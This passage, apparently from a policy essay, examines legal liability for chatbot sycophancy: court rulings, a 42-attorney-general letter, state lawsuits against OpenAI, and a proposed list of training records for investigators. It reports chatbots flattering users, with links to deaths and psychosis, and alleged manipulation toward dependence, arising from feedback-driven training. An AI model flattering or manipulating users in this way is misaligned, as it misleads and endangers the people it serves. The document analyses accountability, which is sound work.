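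Courts have made few relevant findings. In a similar case against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, a judge allowed most of a family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a murder-suicide case to continue alongside a related one in state court (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*). Neither decision established that a chatbot had caused a death or that its developer was at fault.

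The closest thing to a finding on the merits is a March 2026 verdict on social media, in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which favors extending product liability to such features, calls the verdict a landmark. The verdict shows that a jury can blame a company for the way its product holds people's attention. But a feed that recommends videos differs from a chatbot that praises its users, and we can't tell from the verdict how a jury would treat a trait that the company says it never wanted.

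### What the attorneys general have said

In August 2025, the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories warned AI companies about harm to children. The Louisiana Attorney General's announcement quotes the line "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," which applies only to companies that know they are causing harm.

On December 9, 2025, 42 Attorneys General wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They accepted a selection explanation, writing that giving too much influence to feedback such as thumbs-up ratings can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". But they didn't treat this as an excuse, and warned the companies that allowing such outputs might break laws on defective products, warnings to users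 and unfair or deceptive practices.

The letter is inconsistent about the model, though, because its definition of sycophancy, like Georgetown's, attributes an aim to the model. The attorneys general's argument doesn't depend on this, because a company can be liable for a harmful product whether or not the product has aims.

The letter is also good evidence of what companies knew afterward. It cites the 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's account of the April update, and it lists deaths, hospitalizations for psychosis and other incidents, so none of the 13 companies can now plausibly claim they weren't told. But the letter was a warning rather than a ruling, and the attorneys general wrote only that the companies "may" have broken the law.

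Several states have since sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of the company by May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), and the state filed a civil suit in June. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits, mainly accusing OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of a reckless pursuit of profit. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI can still contest all of these accusations.

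Bernard and Hendrix describe how the eight states also cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. This evidence is weak, since training on ratings can produce a flattering model even if the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone. The states would need internal documents to prove that OpenAI was trying to do this. They can show that OpenAI's claims about safety were false without proving it, which is another reason that part of their case looks stronger.

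### Does talk of selection excuse the developer?

Some people may distrust selection explanations because they leave out the people who made the decisions. "Training selected for flattery" doesn't mention who chose the rewards, and a company's lawyers might well prefer it to "we rewarded flattery and released the result". A developer that says every bad trait simply emerges from training can apologize for each one without changing how it trains models.

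A more respectable argument for leniency is that people are bad at judging what was foreseeable once they know what happened. A model has thousands of habits, and after one of them causes trouble, it is easy to trace it back to the reward and conclude that someone should have seen it coming. Harsh liability might also discourage companies from disclosing what went wrong. We know about the thumbs signal mainly because OpenAI published an explanation, but its opponents can now cite that explanation against it, and another company might decide to explain less.

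Both concerns are reasons to be careful with selection explanations, but neither shows that such explanations excuse developers. A good one shows where developers are responsible, because it has to include the signal, its weight, the missing test and the decision to release, and somebody could have acted differently at each of these points. A selection explanation becomes an evasion only when it stops at "training did it" and doesn't trace these steps. Blaming a single manager's bad intentions might be less useful, since the company could dismiss the manager and keep the same training process.

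The hindsight problem is a good defense for a strange habit that nobody had described before, but a poor one for flattery, which researchers had written about for years.

### Records that would make the question answerable

Most of the disagreements about GPT-4o would be easier to settle with documents that OpenAI may or may not have. A company has an incentive not to record its testers' doubts, because a written record could embarrass it in court. Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence, but usually not for failing to create it, so lawmakers or regulators would probably have to require the records. Some of the attorneys general's 16 demands are steps toward this. They asked companies to name the executives responsible for sycophancy and for product releases, log incidents publicly, admit independent auditors, and publish the specific changes they make to training when they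 find a problem.

To find out why a model flatters people and who could have prevented it, an investigator would need the developer to keep:

1. The reward signals used in each update, with their weights, the reasons for any change and the name of whoever approved it.
2. The checkpoints, training data and settings needed to repeat the training with one signal removed or one score adjusted.
3. The source of the example answers, including which models wrote them and what those models had been rewarded for.
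4. A description of who gave the feedback, what instructions they had and whether they were rating replies to their own prompts.
5. The reward scores for matched pairs of flattering and correcting answers, measured before training began.
6. Sycophancy results for every candidate version, including those the company rejected.
7. The testers' comments in their original words, with dates and a list of who received them.
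8. The A/B results, the alternatives considered and a signed explanation of the decision to release.
9. Users' complaints after the release, with the date on which someone at the company first connected them to the trait.
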